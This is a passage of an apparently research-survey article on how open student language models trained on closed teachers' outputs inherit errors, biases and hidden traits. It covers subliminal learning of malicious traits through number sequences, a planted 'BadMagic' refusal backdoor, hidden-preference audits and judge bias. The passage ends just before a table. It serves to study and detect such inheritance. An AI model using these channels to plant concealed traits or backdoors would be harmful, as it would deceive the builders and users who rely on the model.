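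A shared leaning is also weak evidence of inheritance, because so many models lean the same way. *PoliticsBench* (2026) scored models from −100 for the most conservative to +100 for the most liberal. GPT scored 29.1, Gemini 28.4 and Claude 24.8, and of the eight models tested, only Grok did not lean clearly left. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) found more left-leaning than right-leaning content in every training set of the open models they studied. Before any instruction training, the stances of most models already matched those in the data. An open student may therefore lean left before it is trained on its closed teacher's outputs.

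### Traits that pass through unrelated data

All these biases were visible in the training text to anyone who looked in the right place. Subliminal learning, by contrast, transfers a trait through data that has no meaningful connection to it. In the main experiment of *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) told GPT-4.1 nano, a closed OpenAI model, that it loved owls, then had it continue sequences of numbers. They threw out every reply that wasn't a plain list of numbers, kept 10,000 of the rest and used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on them.

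When asked for its favourite animal, this student named the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before training. Control students trained on numbers from an unprompted copy showed no comparable change, and neither did students whose teacher was prompted to prefer a different animal. Putting the number sequences in the prompt, without any training, also had no effect, which suggests that the numbers contain no message the model could simply read.

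Harmful traits passed in the same way. Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure computer code, which is known to make models give harmful answers on other subjects. A student trained on numbers generated by this teacher gave harmful answers to about 10% of neutral prompts, against less than 1% for the controls, even though the team had removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The figure was about 8% when the student was trained instead on the teacher's written solutions to school mathematics problems, of which the team kept only correct and harmless-looking ones. Checking answers for correctness, as many builders do, doesn't remove such a trait.

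More data can strengthen the effect. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026), a teacher with a malicious system prompt wrote only numbers, and the share of unsafe judgments from its students rose from 2.0% to 33.7% as the dataset grew. Numbers from another teacher raised students' scores on mathematics benchmarks. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that the effect also grows with the amount of data in models that process images as well as text.

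A student model can also pick up its teacher's values from training data that contains no opinion questions. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) compared students of teachers with contrasting opinions, using only tasks such as mathematics problems as training data. All three students leaned towards their own teacher's side on average, although two did so by only about 1 to 4 points.

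### The argument from shared starting weights

Cloud and colleagues explain subliminal learning with a theorem about a teacher and student that start from the same weights. The argument is short if the student learns by reducing the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. Suppose a small training step changes the teacher's weights by Δ_T. On any set of prompts, the teacher's outputs then change by about JΔ_T, where the matrix J describes how each output responds to each weight. Because the student starts from the same weights, it has the same J. A small step towards the teacher's outputs, with learning rate η, changes the student's weights by:

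Δ_S = η Jᵀ J Δ_T

The overlap between the two changes is then:

Δ_S · Δ_T = η ‖J Δ_T‖² ≥ 0

So the student can't move in the opposite direction to the teacher, whatever the prompts are about. If the teacher's training changed its outputs on those prompts, the student moves partly in the same direction and usually acquires some of what the teacher learned.

For example, suppose a model has just two weights, a and b. Its owl score is a, and its output on an unrelated task is a + b. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises a by 0.1, which also raises the unrelated output by 0.1. A student that copies this output by gradient descent raises each weight by 0.05, so its owl score rises by 0.05. Now suppose the student is a different model, whose owl score is also a but whose unrelated output is b − a. To raise that output by 0.1, gradient descent raises b by 0.05 and lowers a by 0.05, so the student's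 owl score falls by 0.05.

The theorem covers one small step, while real fine-tuning takes many steps on sampled text. It also doesn't apply directly to the owl experiment, because the preference there came from a prompt and the teacher's weights never changed. But when Cloud and colleagues repeated that experiment with fine-tuned teachers, preferences still passed to the students.

Most tests across model families fit the theorem. Numbers generated by GPT-4.1 nano did not reliably pass on a preference to the open Qwen2.5-7B, nor did Qwen's numbers to GPT-4.1 nano. Among four OpenAI models, only GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o influenced each other, and an OpenAI developer has reportedly said that these two share their starting weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested whether preferences for three animals passed between OLMo and Qwen, two open families, in either direction.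 In four of the six cases the student named the animal less often than before, and the largest rise was from 11.9% to 13.2%.

*Beyond Owls* (2026) found the same limit for a skill. An open Qwen3.6 teacher that had learned to count letters answered unrelated Alpaca instructions in ordinary prose. A student with the same starting weights became 16.8 points better at counting letters after training on those answers. A student from the Nemotron family scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control.

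### Drift along a trait direction

The theorem doesn't show how the effect builds up over thousands of training steps. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, studied this with open Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. They begin with a preference gap, which measures how much more probable an answer becomes when a model has the biased prompt:

gap = log P(answer | biased prompt) − average of log P(answer | neutral prompt)

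The gap is averaged over several neutral prompts. If a number sequence has a probability of 0.0012 with the owl prompt and 0.0010 with a neutral one, the gap is log 1.2 ≈ 0.18. Single answers can have negative gaps, but the average over the biased teacher's own answers can't be negative, because it equals the KL divergence between the teacher's biased and neutral distributions, averaged over the neutral prompts.

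A student that starts from the same weights as the teacher assigns the same gaps, so training on the teacher's answers tends to push it towards the state it would be in if it had the biased prompt. Liu and colleagues call this the trait direction. Each example pushes the student only slightly, and the correlation between an example's gap and the movement it caused in one step was 0.05 to 0.27. When the researchers sorted the data into ten groups by gap and trained a separate student on each, the correlation between a group's average gap and the student's movement after 200 steps was 0.77 to 0.85.

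They then added a penalty that applied whenever the student moved outside a narrow band along this direction. In the Qwen student trained on a malicious teacher's outputs, the penalty cut harmful answers from 29.55% to 6.45% with no loss of accuracy on the number task. Llama students lost about 4 points of accuracy when the team used the penalty against animal preferences. The method also requires the builder to know which trait to look for.

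To test transfer between families, the team had each teacher write 40,000 number sequences. Each student first scored the sequences for the preference gap and then trained on the 10,000 with the highest scores, which should favour transfer. These are the percentages of harmful answers after training:

| Teacher | Qwen student | Llama student | Gemma student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 45.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
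| Llama | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Gemma | 0.0 | 0.8 | 8.2 |

The Llama results are weak evidence about model families, since Llama students hardly acquired the trait even from Llama teachers. For Qwen and Gemma, the difference between same-family and other-family teachers is large. In the matching owl experiments, several students with a teacher from another family moved in the trait direction at first but later drifted back. A high gap at the start of training is evidently not enough to pass on the trait, and the study doesn't fully explain why these students drift back.

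A biased model can also influence a student by judging its answers. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had the open Qwen2.5-7B write five number sequences for each prompt. A second copy, told to love a certain animal, picked the sequences with the highest and lowest preference gaps. Training the first copy to favour the judge's choices raised its preference for lions by 9.5 points and for cats by 5.5, relative to a control. Each comparison gave the student only one bit of information, but the judge and student were the same model, and the team tested no other pairings. The main method also needs the judge's token probabilities, so it is unclear whether it would work with a closed judge that returns only a verdict.

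### A closed teacher and an unrelated student

Outsiders cannot start a student from a closed model's weights, so an open student will rarely share them. If subliminal learning strictly required shared weights, it could not occur in most black-box distillation. In their first announcement of the effect, *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) stated that it occurs only when teacher and student have the same base model. In the 2026 version, they also allow for models matched in behaviour.

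Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, have since found transfer without any of the shared properties they tested. They used small open models that had not gone through instruction training, mostly from the Pythia family, and trained thousands of students on number sequences from teachers with an animal preference. They counted a student as clearly affected if its probability of naming the animal was higher than that of every control student. The last column gives the typical gain among the affected students only:

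| Teacher and student | Students clearly affected | Median gain among them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Chance can't explain these counts. Between Pythia and OLMo, for example, 774 students beat every control, while chance alone would rarely produce more than 229. So shared starting weights greatly strengthen the effect but aren't necessary. Without them the gains were usually tiny, and the medians overstate the typical gain because they exclude unaffected students. Some of the strongest results between different Pythia models came after very long training that had damaged the student's general language ability.

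Part of the signal was in how often numbers appeared. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers that occurred as often as the teacher's first numbers. These still produced 40–92% of the original transfer in Pythia models and 5–36% in OLMo models. In earlier experiments with larger, instruction-trained models, scrambling the numbers removed most of the effect, so the result may not extend to the models that builders normally use.

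The same study found that transfer between different models was much more regular when students learned from the teacher's token probabilities, with an effect in 26 of 30 pairs. A service that returns only text doesn't allow this kind of training. The risk looks small for a student trained only on numbers generated by an unrelated closed teacher.

But builders mostly train models on sentences, which can pass on a bias in more ways. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes an experiment by Draganov and colleagues in which a dataset of concise answers carried a bias from one model family to another, and none of the defences they tried could reliably detect it. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) also notes that transfer between models is possible when the prompts cover many subjects, although it is most consistent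 within one model.

Such text probably contains slight differences in word choice that have much the same meaning for any language model. This would also explain why the Nemotron student in *Beyond Owls* learned nothing about counting letters from its teacher's prose, because a preference can affect word choice but skill at counting letters hardly can. The words that reveal a given bias also vary with the teacher, according to *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, so a filter built for one closed model may miss the same bias in another. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) groups these effects as covert influence, in which a human reader or a judging model can find little or no trace of the bias in the training data.

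Different starting weights therefore give some protection against signals hidden in numbers, but a builder shouldn't rely on them when the data is ordinary prose. The size of the risk in practice is unclear, because the researchers in these experiments deliberately gave their teachers the hidden trait, often a very strong one. A commercial model's unprompted leanings may be weaker, but its builders and customers also know less about them.

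Earlier distillation might weaken the protection further. In a test with small classifiers of handwritten digits, Cloud and colleagues found that a student with different starting weights could still acquire its teacher's hidden knowledge if it had first learned to behave like the teacher's starting model. They point out that companies commonly train one model to imitate another. An open model that has already learned from a closed model's answers could therefore be more likely to acquire that model's hidden traits when trained on its answers again, but nobody seems to have tested this with large language models.

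## Finding out whether a student's mistake came from its teacher

In most of the experiments on planted errors and biases, the researchers knew what was wrong with the teacher and looked for it in the student. A builder usually starts with a student that gets something wrong and a closed teacher that can't be inspected. The teacher may be responsible, but there are at least four other explanations, and they predict different things:

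| Explanation | Teacher's answer | Starting model's answer | Further prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher was wrong | The same mistake | Often right, or wrong in another way | Students of other teachers make the mistake less often |
| The student lacks capacity | Right | Usually wrong | A larger student trained on the same text does better |
| The prompts did not cover the case | Right | Right or wrong | Teacher answers to similar prompts fix it |
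| The starting model had the fault | Right or wrong | The same mistake | Students of other teachers often keep the mistake |
| The question is hard for every model | Usually wrong | Usually wrong | Unrelated models miss it too |

Several of these can be true at once. For example, a starting model may already have a misconception that the teacher's text then reinforces.

A teacher can be the source of a mistake even if it answers the question correctly once. If it makes the mistake in 20% of its samples, ten samples will all be right about 11% of the time, and twenty samples about 1% of the time. The builder should also send the question without the student's attempt, since including it could lead the builder to blame the teacher for a mistake that the student made first. In *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a teacher had to continue a student's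 faulty solution. As the teacher saw more of the solution, its share of correct endings fell from 82% to 29%, and the share that ended in the student's wrong answer rose from 1% to 35%.

An answer key or a person should mark the answers, because a judging model related to the teacher may accept the teacher's mistakes as correct.

### Shared misses and the control student

Suppose a builder tests both models on 1,000 questions. The teacher misses 200, the student misses 300, and both miss 150. This overlap doesn't show that all 150 shared mistakes, half of the student's total, came from the teacher, because two models with independent errors would still share 0.2 × 0.3 × 1,000 = 60 misses on average.

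Errors are rarely independent, since some questions are harder than others. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that separates the two parts of the overlap. They use it for models that judge true and false claims, but it works for any two sets of right and wrong marks:

share missed by both = p_T p_S + ρ √[p_T(1 − p_T)] √[p_S(1 − p_S)]

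Here p_T and p_S are the error rates of the teacher and student, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is 0.49 in the example. The overlap could be anything from zero to 200 questions, because the teacher misses only 200. A high correlation is not enough to show that the student's errors came from the teacher, because difficult questions would produce one even if the student had never seen the teacher's text.

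The builder therefore needs a control student trained on answers from a source other than this teacher. Suppose the control also misses 300 questions, 110 of which the teacher misses too (ρ = 0.27). Those 110 shared misses can't have come from the teacher. The original student shares 150 misses with the teacher, so the excess of 150 − 110 = 40, or about 13% of the student's mistakes, suggests inheritance.

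| | Teacher wrong (200 questions) | Teacher right (800 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Student misses | 150 (75%) | 150 (19%) |
| Control misses | 110 (55%) | 190 (24%) |

The student and the control both score 70%, so their overall accuracy doesn't distinguish them. But the student does better than the control where the teacher is right and worse where the teacher is wrong, as we would expect if the student had learned from this teacher.

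The figure of 40 is a net difference, since the student alone will have missed some of the questions that the teacher missed, and the control alone will have missed others. The standard error is about 6 to 12 questions, depending on how their misses overlap, so the choice of questions is unlikely to explain the difference. Differences between training runs might explain it, so it is worth training several students of each kind.

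The figure of 40 also depends on the source of the control's training answers. If that source makes some of the same mistakes as the teacher, 40 is too low. If its answers trained the control to avoid mistakes that the starting model already made, some of the 40 are mistakes that the teacher failed to correct but did not cause.

*A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) made this kind of comparison with over 4,000 models. The teachers were open models that classified images or sounds, plus some tiny language models. One control started from the teacher's initial weights and learned from the true labels in a different order. The other learned from a "teacher" that gave every class the same probability.

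On TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs, students at first resembled their teachers barely more than the controls did. The team then trained new teachers on randomly altered images. Students that relied heavily on these teachers matched the teachers' wrong answers about 12 percentage points more often than the best control did. Agreement on the teachers' right answers rose much less. Part of this difference may be unavoidable, because models already tend to agree on questions the teacher gets right, leaving less room for an increase.

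In the same test, the most accurate students came from the uninformative teacher and scored 65.7%, compared with 64.4% for the best students of a real teacher. A gain in accuracy after distillation is therefore weak evidence that the student learned anything specific from its teacher. These students learned from their teachers' probabilities and the true labels, so the effects may differ in size for students that learn from text alone.

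### Identical wrong answers

Two models can miss the same question for unrelated reasons. If they both give the same wrong date of birth, a common source is much more likely, because there are so many other wrong dates. A simple statistic captures this:

identical-error rate = questions with the same wrong answer from both models / questions that both models miss

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, calculated this rate for every pair of models on two public leaderboards. The calculation needs only the models' answers and an answer key, so it works for closed models too. On Helm, which had 71 models and four-option questions, the average was 60%, compared with the one third expected if wrong answers were chosen at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the average was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% expected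 by chance.

Chance is therefore much too low a baseline, and the control student's rate is a better one. Suppose the student in the example gives the teacher's exact wrong answer on 120 of their 150 shared misses (80%), and the control does so on 55 of its 110 (50%). The student has 65 more identical errors than the control but only 40 more shared misses. The other 25 are probably questions that the student would have missed anyway, but on which the teacher's text changed its wrong answer. Counting shared misses alone would not detect this change.

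The control model should be about as accurate as the student. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same architecture made more of the same errors, but so did more accurate models, even after accounting for company and architecture. A student that improves for any reason may therefore start to make more of its teacher's mistakes.

A very high rate of shared wrong answers doesn't show which model learned from the other. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them. One may derive from the other, or both may derive from a common source.

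Nearly all models give the same wrong answer to some questions. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) describes 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models in its test got wrong. On one of them, every model chose the same wrong option, and on six more, 36 of the 37 did. If the models had guessed at random, only about 23% would have chosen the most popular wrong option. A common misconception or a mistake in the answer key could cause this agreement, so a builder should read such questions before attributing a student's mistake to its teacher.

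Choosing a control from a different model family doesn't remove the problem, because models from different families still share errors. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models with 1.7 billion to 405 billion weights, using small classifiers applied to each model's hidden states. With one type of classifier, the correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower across families (8.9%, compared with 9.8% within a family), and with another type of classifier it was slightly higher.

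The same study has a method for finding shared errors without an answer key. For example, the builder asks each model separately whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether 61 is larger than 72. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them, so if the teacher and the student each accept both, they share an error. The method needs only text from the teacher, but it can't detect an error when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. After Gorbett and colleagues corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, the check caught 30% to 78% of the shared errors in the models' text answers, depending on the test. The builder would still need a control to find out how many of those errors the student inherited.

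### Changing one thing at a time

Overlapping errors are only indirect evidence. To show that the teacher caused a mistake, the builder has to change something and see whether the mistake changes too.

Testing the starting model takes the least work and doesn't involve the teacher. If the starting model already gave the same wrong answer as often as the student does now, training on the teacher's outputs at most failed to correct it. The comparison can be unfair if the starting model hasn't been trained to follow instructions, because it may have learned the answer and still not give it in the expected form. Comparing the student with a control student avoids this problem.

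A builder can check whether a mistake came from the teacher by sending the same prompts to a second teacher and training a new student from the same starting weights. Li and colleagues used this kind of control with open Qwen3 models in their *ErrOPD* experiments. One student tended to write past the end of a list. On-policy distillation from a teacher that sometimes stopped early stopped this, but the student then began to end lists too soon in about 9% of its samples. Distillation from a teacher that had learned from complete lists fixed the original problem just as well, and its student stopped early in fewer than 0.1% of samples. The early stops therefore came from the first teacher, rather than from the student overcorrecting.

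Another useful control is a student trained without a teacher. *Inherited or Learned?* (2026) compares such students with some trained only on the teacher's text and others trained with full distillation. This separates what the text passes on from what requires more access to the teacher.

Training a larger student on the same stored text helps to show whether a mistake was inherited or came from limited capacity. A mistake due to limited capacity should become rarer, while one that the teacher makes regularly should remain or become more common. Mason-Williams and colleagues found that the bias towards copying a teacher's errors could increase with the student's capacity. Using a student from another model family is a less decisive test. Hidden traits pass most easily between models with the same starting weights, so a fault that disappears in the new student could still have come from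 the teacher.

The builder can also train students on different versions of the data. Suppose 200 training examples contain the suspected mistake. One student trains on the original data, a second on data with those 200 examples replaced by unrelated ones, and a third on data with those 200 answers corrected. If the second student makes the mistake less often than the first, the first was learning it from the teacher's text. If only the third does, the student probably had the fault already or lacked the right information. This works only for mistakes that someone can find in the text, not for hidden traits.

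If no training example resembles the failed question, a gap in the training data probably caused the mistake. To test this, researchers can collect the teacher's answers to similar prompts, add them to the training data and retrain the student.

Only the coverage test needs new training text from the original teacher. The builder also has to ask the teacher the test questions several times to estimate how often it makes each mistake. Everything else can use stored text, other models or outside corrections. The provider may retire the teacher, so it makes sense to collect these answers along with the training data.

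### Error profiles and resemblance

*GenRecal* (2025) compares the kinds of mistakes that teacher and student make. It presents a distillation method for models that process images and text, and this method needs an open teacher because it uses the teacher's hidden states. The researchers sorted wrong answers from four tests into five types. They did the same for a student that had only supervised fine-tuning:

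| | Fine-tuned student | GenRecal student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 520 | 360 | 340 |
| Perception or reading text | 28% | 34% | 35% |
| Spatial | 14% | 16% | 17% |
| Calculation | 22% | 19% | 18% |
| Reasoning | 23% | 19% | 18% |
| Hallucination | 13% | 12% | 12% |
| Expected calibration error (ECE) | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Average confidence when wrong | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.55 |

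The paper concludes that distillation passed on the teacher's error structure and calibration. The GenRecal student's error profile is closer to the teacher's than the fine-tuned student's is, but this is weak evidence that it inherited the teacher's mistakes. Multiplying each error type's share by the model's total errors shows that the GenRecal student made fewer mistakes of every type than the fine-tuned one. For example, it made about 68 reasoning errors, compared with about 120 for the fine-tuned student and 61 for the teacher. A student that became nearly as accurate as the teacher in some other way might have had much the same profile. The comparison also doesn't show whether the student and teacher missed the same questions. Testing a control student with about 360 errors and counting identical wrong answers would help show whether the mistakes were inherited. Both checks are possible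 with a closed teacher, although the GenRecal method isn't.

Hasan tested how easily a judge could tell a student's answers from its teacher's. The measure is the distinguishing advantage:

advantage = |share of correct identifications − 0.5|

Zero means the judge does no better than guessing, and 0.5 means it is always right. The teacher was an open Qwen model with 3 billion weights, and the student had 0.5 billion. The judge, a small Llama model, saw one answer from each and had to pick the teacher's. It judged every pair twice, once in each order, and Hasan kept only the pairs on which it made the same choice both times.

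Before distillation, the judge identified the teacher in 65.8% of these pairs, an advantage of 0.158. After distillation, it did so in 58.1%, an advantage of 0.081. The judge also became less consistent, and the share of pairs that counted fell from 64% to 53%. The remaining differences were largest for prompts about style and format, prompts with typos or other noise, technical questions and coding.

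This method needs only text, so a builder can use it with a closed teacher. But it measures overall resemblance, so a student that copied only its teacher's good answers and layout would also become harder to tell apart from it. The comparison was with the student before distillation, so some of the change might have come from fine-tuning on any well-written answers. A control trained on another teacher's text would show how much. To study mistakes, a builder could run the same test on only the questions both models get wrong.

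### Finding a preference without knowing the topic

All these checks begin with a known mistake or a set of test questions, so they may miss a hidden preference, such as one for a particular brand of drink. *Distill to Detect* (Talaei, Chinta and colleagues, 2026) describes a method from Stanford University for finding such preferences when nobody knows what to ask about.

The method compares a suspected model with the model it started from. The builder freezes the starting model and adds a cartridge, a short block of trainable internal values placed before every prompt. Using ordinary requests unrelated to the preference, the builder trains the cartridge to bring the combined model's token probabilities as close as possible to the suspected model's. The cartridge is too small to copy every difference, so it mostly captures the strongest consistent one. The combined model then shows the preference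 more openly, and an automated auditor questions it.

The researchers gave an open Llama model with 3 billion weights a hidden preference for either owls or Fanta through subliminal learning, using token probabilities instead of text. They chose versions of the model that showed the preference when asked about the topic but not elsewhere. They then ran 30 audits of each model with Petri, an auditing program instructed to look for preferences. Petri found the owl preference in 37% of audits before the treatment and 70% after, and the Fanta preference in 33% before and 100% after.

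Larger add-ons and full copies of the suspected model worked much less well, apparently because they also learned not to express the preference on other topics. Of five cartridge lengths from 4 to 64 tokens, 16 tokens amplified the preference most. With an open Qwen3 model, detection rose from 12% to 40% for owls and from 8% to 47% for Fanta, so a single audit would still miss the preference more than half the time.

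The method needs the suspected model's token probabilities and a copy of the starting model. A builder has both for an open student, even if its teacher is closed, but can't use the method on the closed teacher. Talaei and colleagues describe a version for text-only services as an open problem. They also expect weaker results if a bias is spread across many small changes. A preference learned from a closed teacher's text might well be spread this way. They leave political framing and demographic stereotypes for future work.

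A positive result shows that the student acquired a preference after its starting point, but not that the preference came from the teacher. To find out whether it did, the builder would have to apply the same method to a control student and see whether that student has the preference too.

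## Judges and benchmarks that share the teacher's faults

A test can miss an inherited mistake if the model or answer key behind it makes the same mistake. In the last section's example, a student and a control student each answered 700 of 1,000 questions correctly. Suppose the builder had no answer key and marked both against the teacher's answers instead. Then:

measured accuracy = true accuracy + share with the teacher's wrong answer − share right where the teacher is wrong

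The student gives the teacher's exact wrong answer on 120 questions and is right on 50 that the teacher gets wrong, so it scores 70 + 12 − 5 = 77%. The control's figures are 55 and 90, so it scores 70 + 5.5 − 9 = 66.5%. The two models are equally accurate, but the one that copied more of the teacher's mistakes scores 10.5 points higher.

In their study of correlated errors, Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark other models on the HELM leaderboard. Each model used as a judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, and underrated more accurate ones.

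### A judge related to the teacher

Builders often evaluate open-ended chat by having a strong model pick the better of two replies, and that model may also have written the student's training text. Preference leakage is the inflation of a student's score when the judge is the student's teacher or a related model. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes three such relationships. The judge and teacher can be the same model, one can be derived from the other through fine-tuning or training on its outputs, or both can belong to the same family, such as OpenAI's GPT models.

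The team had three models answer the same 30,000 prompts: the closed GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the open Llama 3.3 70B. They fine-tuned a separate copy of Mistral-7B on each set of answers, and did the same with Qwen2.5-14B. Both students started without instruction training, which made it less likely that they had already been trained on another model's outputs. The teachers then judged pairs of students on their answers to questions from Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

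A high score from the teacher could mean that the student is good, so the team compared how two judges rated the same pair of students. On AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4o preferred its own Mistral student to Gemini's in 55.1% of comparisons, while Gemini preferred GPT-4o's student in 36.8%. GPT-4o's figure is 19.9% above the average of the two judges' figures, 45.95%. Gemini preferred its own student in 63.2% of comparisons and GPT-4o preferred Gemini's student in 44.9%, so Gemini's figure is 16.9% above the average for that student. The preference leakage score is the mean of 19.9% and 16.9%, or 18.4%. When the students are about equally good, the score is close to the gap between the judges in percentage points (here 55.1 − 36.8 = 18.3).

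The table gives the average score over the two question sets, including a later test with Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

| Pair of teachers and judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| Gemini and Claude | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4o and Claude | 10.4% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |
| Llama and Claude | −3.5% | 0.9% |

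The last two rows are near zero, so using the teacher as the judge doesn't always distort a comparison. The score combines both judges' leanings, so it can't show which judge is responsible. When three people compared the students' answers to 100 questions, their choices suggested that Gemini favoured its own students most and Llama favoured its own least.

The inflation was smaller when the judge was a model related to the teacher rather than the teacher itself. For the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, inflation fell from 23.6% to 8.9% with GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro as judges, and to 2.8% with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro. But it stayed at 19–22% when the students' teachers had themselves been trained on the judges' text. A student of an open teacher can therefore still get inflated scores from a closed judge if the teacher was trained on that judge's text.

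Much of the preference seems to come from style. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their distinctive style, the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%, and the score for Llama and Gemini fell from 18.8% to 14.6%. The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers, so asking them whether they do is a poor check. A small classifier, however, correctly identified which of three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time.

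*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found that, in four open model families, a model got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from its own family's judge than from the other judges. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for other families mostly measured which family was better. Judges gave text from their own family about twice the probability per token that they gave other text, and adjusting for this reduced the measured family preference by 61%. A student trained on a teacher's text presumably also writes text to which the teacher assigns high probability.

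Only some judges favour models from their own family. *Play Favorites* (2025) found this preference in GPT and Claude judges but not in Llama or Mistral judges. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) found no consistent family advantage with GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 as judges, and *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) found none with Qwen or Granite judges. The last two papers each covered one narrow task, so they don't rule out a preference in general chat.

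Li and colleagues found that the score rose with the share of the teacher's text in the training data, and that no share was small enough to be safe. The score was only 5.2% when the teachers chose between two answers for the student to learn from, instead of writing the answers themselves.

They also tried to correct a GPT-4 judge's bias on pairs of answers that people had already compared, some of them from GPT-related students such as Vicuna. At first, the judge wrongly favoured the related answer 17.8 points more often than it wrongly rejected it. Warning the judge about bias did not reduce this gap (18.3), while asking for step-by-step reasoning cut it to 15.6. An adjustment estimated from similar held-out comparisons cut it to 7.3. One of the paper's two descriptions of the answer pairs includes GPT-4's own answers, so some of this bias may be a preference for GPT-4 itself.

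### A teacher that has seen the test

A benchmark with an answer key avoids a biased judge, but the teacher may have trained on the questions. Searching the student's training data for test questions won't detect knowledge of them that the student gained from the teacher's outputs.

In an extreme case, Mansurov, Sakip and Aji (2024), in *Data Laundering*, trained small open teachers on the questions and answers of GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. They then trained students on a separate set of medical exam questions, using the teachers' raw scores for each answer option. One student, a two-layer version of BERT (a small language model from 2018), reached 73.9% on GPQA, close to the 77.3% of OpenAI's o1. Without such a teacher, it scored 25.8%, about the same as guessing. With the teacher, it still scored 50% when the team replaced every answer option in the medical questions with the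 same meaningless string. This method needs the teacher's raw scores, so it can't be used with services that return only text.

In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (October 2026) tested whether text alone could pass on benchmark knowledge. They fine-tuned open Qwen and Gemma teachers on GPQA, then trained students from the same families on either 3,000 number sequences or 3,000 answers to general questions. All four students improved on GPQA, by an average of 3.2 points when trained on number sequences and 4.8 when trained on answers. The improvement from number sequences looks like subliminal learning.

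But a control makes the number result on GPQA much weaker. The team also trained Qwen3-0.6B on text from a clean teacher, one that they had not fine-tuned on the benchmark:

| Test and training text | Before training | Clean teacher | Benchmark-trained teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, numbers | 26.3% | 28.3% | 29.8% |
| GPQA, prose | 26.3% | 26.3% | 31.3% |
| ARC-Challenge, numbers | 50.0% | 47.4% | 56.3% |
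| ARC-Challenge, prose | 50.0% | 49.2% | 57.3% |

The difference between the two teachers on GPQA is 1.5 points with numbers, or three of the 198 questions, and ten questions with prose. Guessing scores 25%, so even the best of these students knew very few of the answers.

The differences on ARC-Challenge, a larger set of school science questions, are more convincing, but the teacher for that test had trained on ARC's separate training questions, so the student may have learned a real skill rather than leaked answers. Most of the results come from a single training run, and no student had a teacher from another model family. The study is therefore weak evidence of how much an unrelated closed teacher would pass on.

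The results were quite different for a planted refusal habit. The teachers learned to refuse any request that contained a trigger, such as the word "BadMagic", and did so at least 98.5% of the time. Students trained on their text refused only 1.7% of triggered requests on average, compared with 2.2% before training. Students trained on the teachers' token probabilities refused 20% on average, and one refused 85.5%. This is probably because the training prompts rarely triggered the refusal, so it hardly appeared in the text, whereas benchmark training changed the teacher's answers more broadly.

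The team first counted refusals by searching for the teacher's exact refusal sentence. They found it in none of the students' outputs because the students had reworded it, so this method would have missed even the 85.5%.

A builder usually can't find out whether a closed teacher trained on the test questions. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) argues that leaked questions seldom change which model comes first. That helps someone choosing between models, but inflated scores still make it hard for a builder to measure how much the student improved.

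### Agreement with the teacher

Builders can also measure success by how often the student agrees with its teacher. Pawelek's *Distillation by Prompt* measured this agreement, then checked the same outputs against human underwriters' decisions. The teacher was the closed Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the student was an open Gemma model. The models read loan applicants' bank statements and gave each a confidence score from 0 to 10. Pawelek did not train the student, but added a checklist to its prompt of things the teacher had noticed and the student had missed, such as deposits that were really other loans.

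The last column below is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen funded application above a randomly chosen unfunded one, with ties counting as half:

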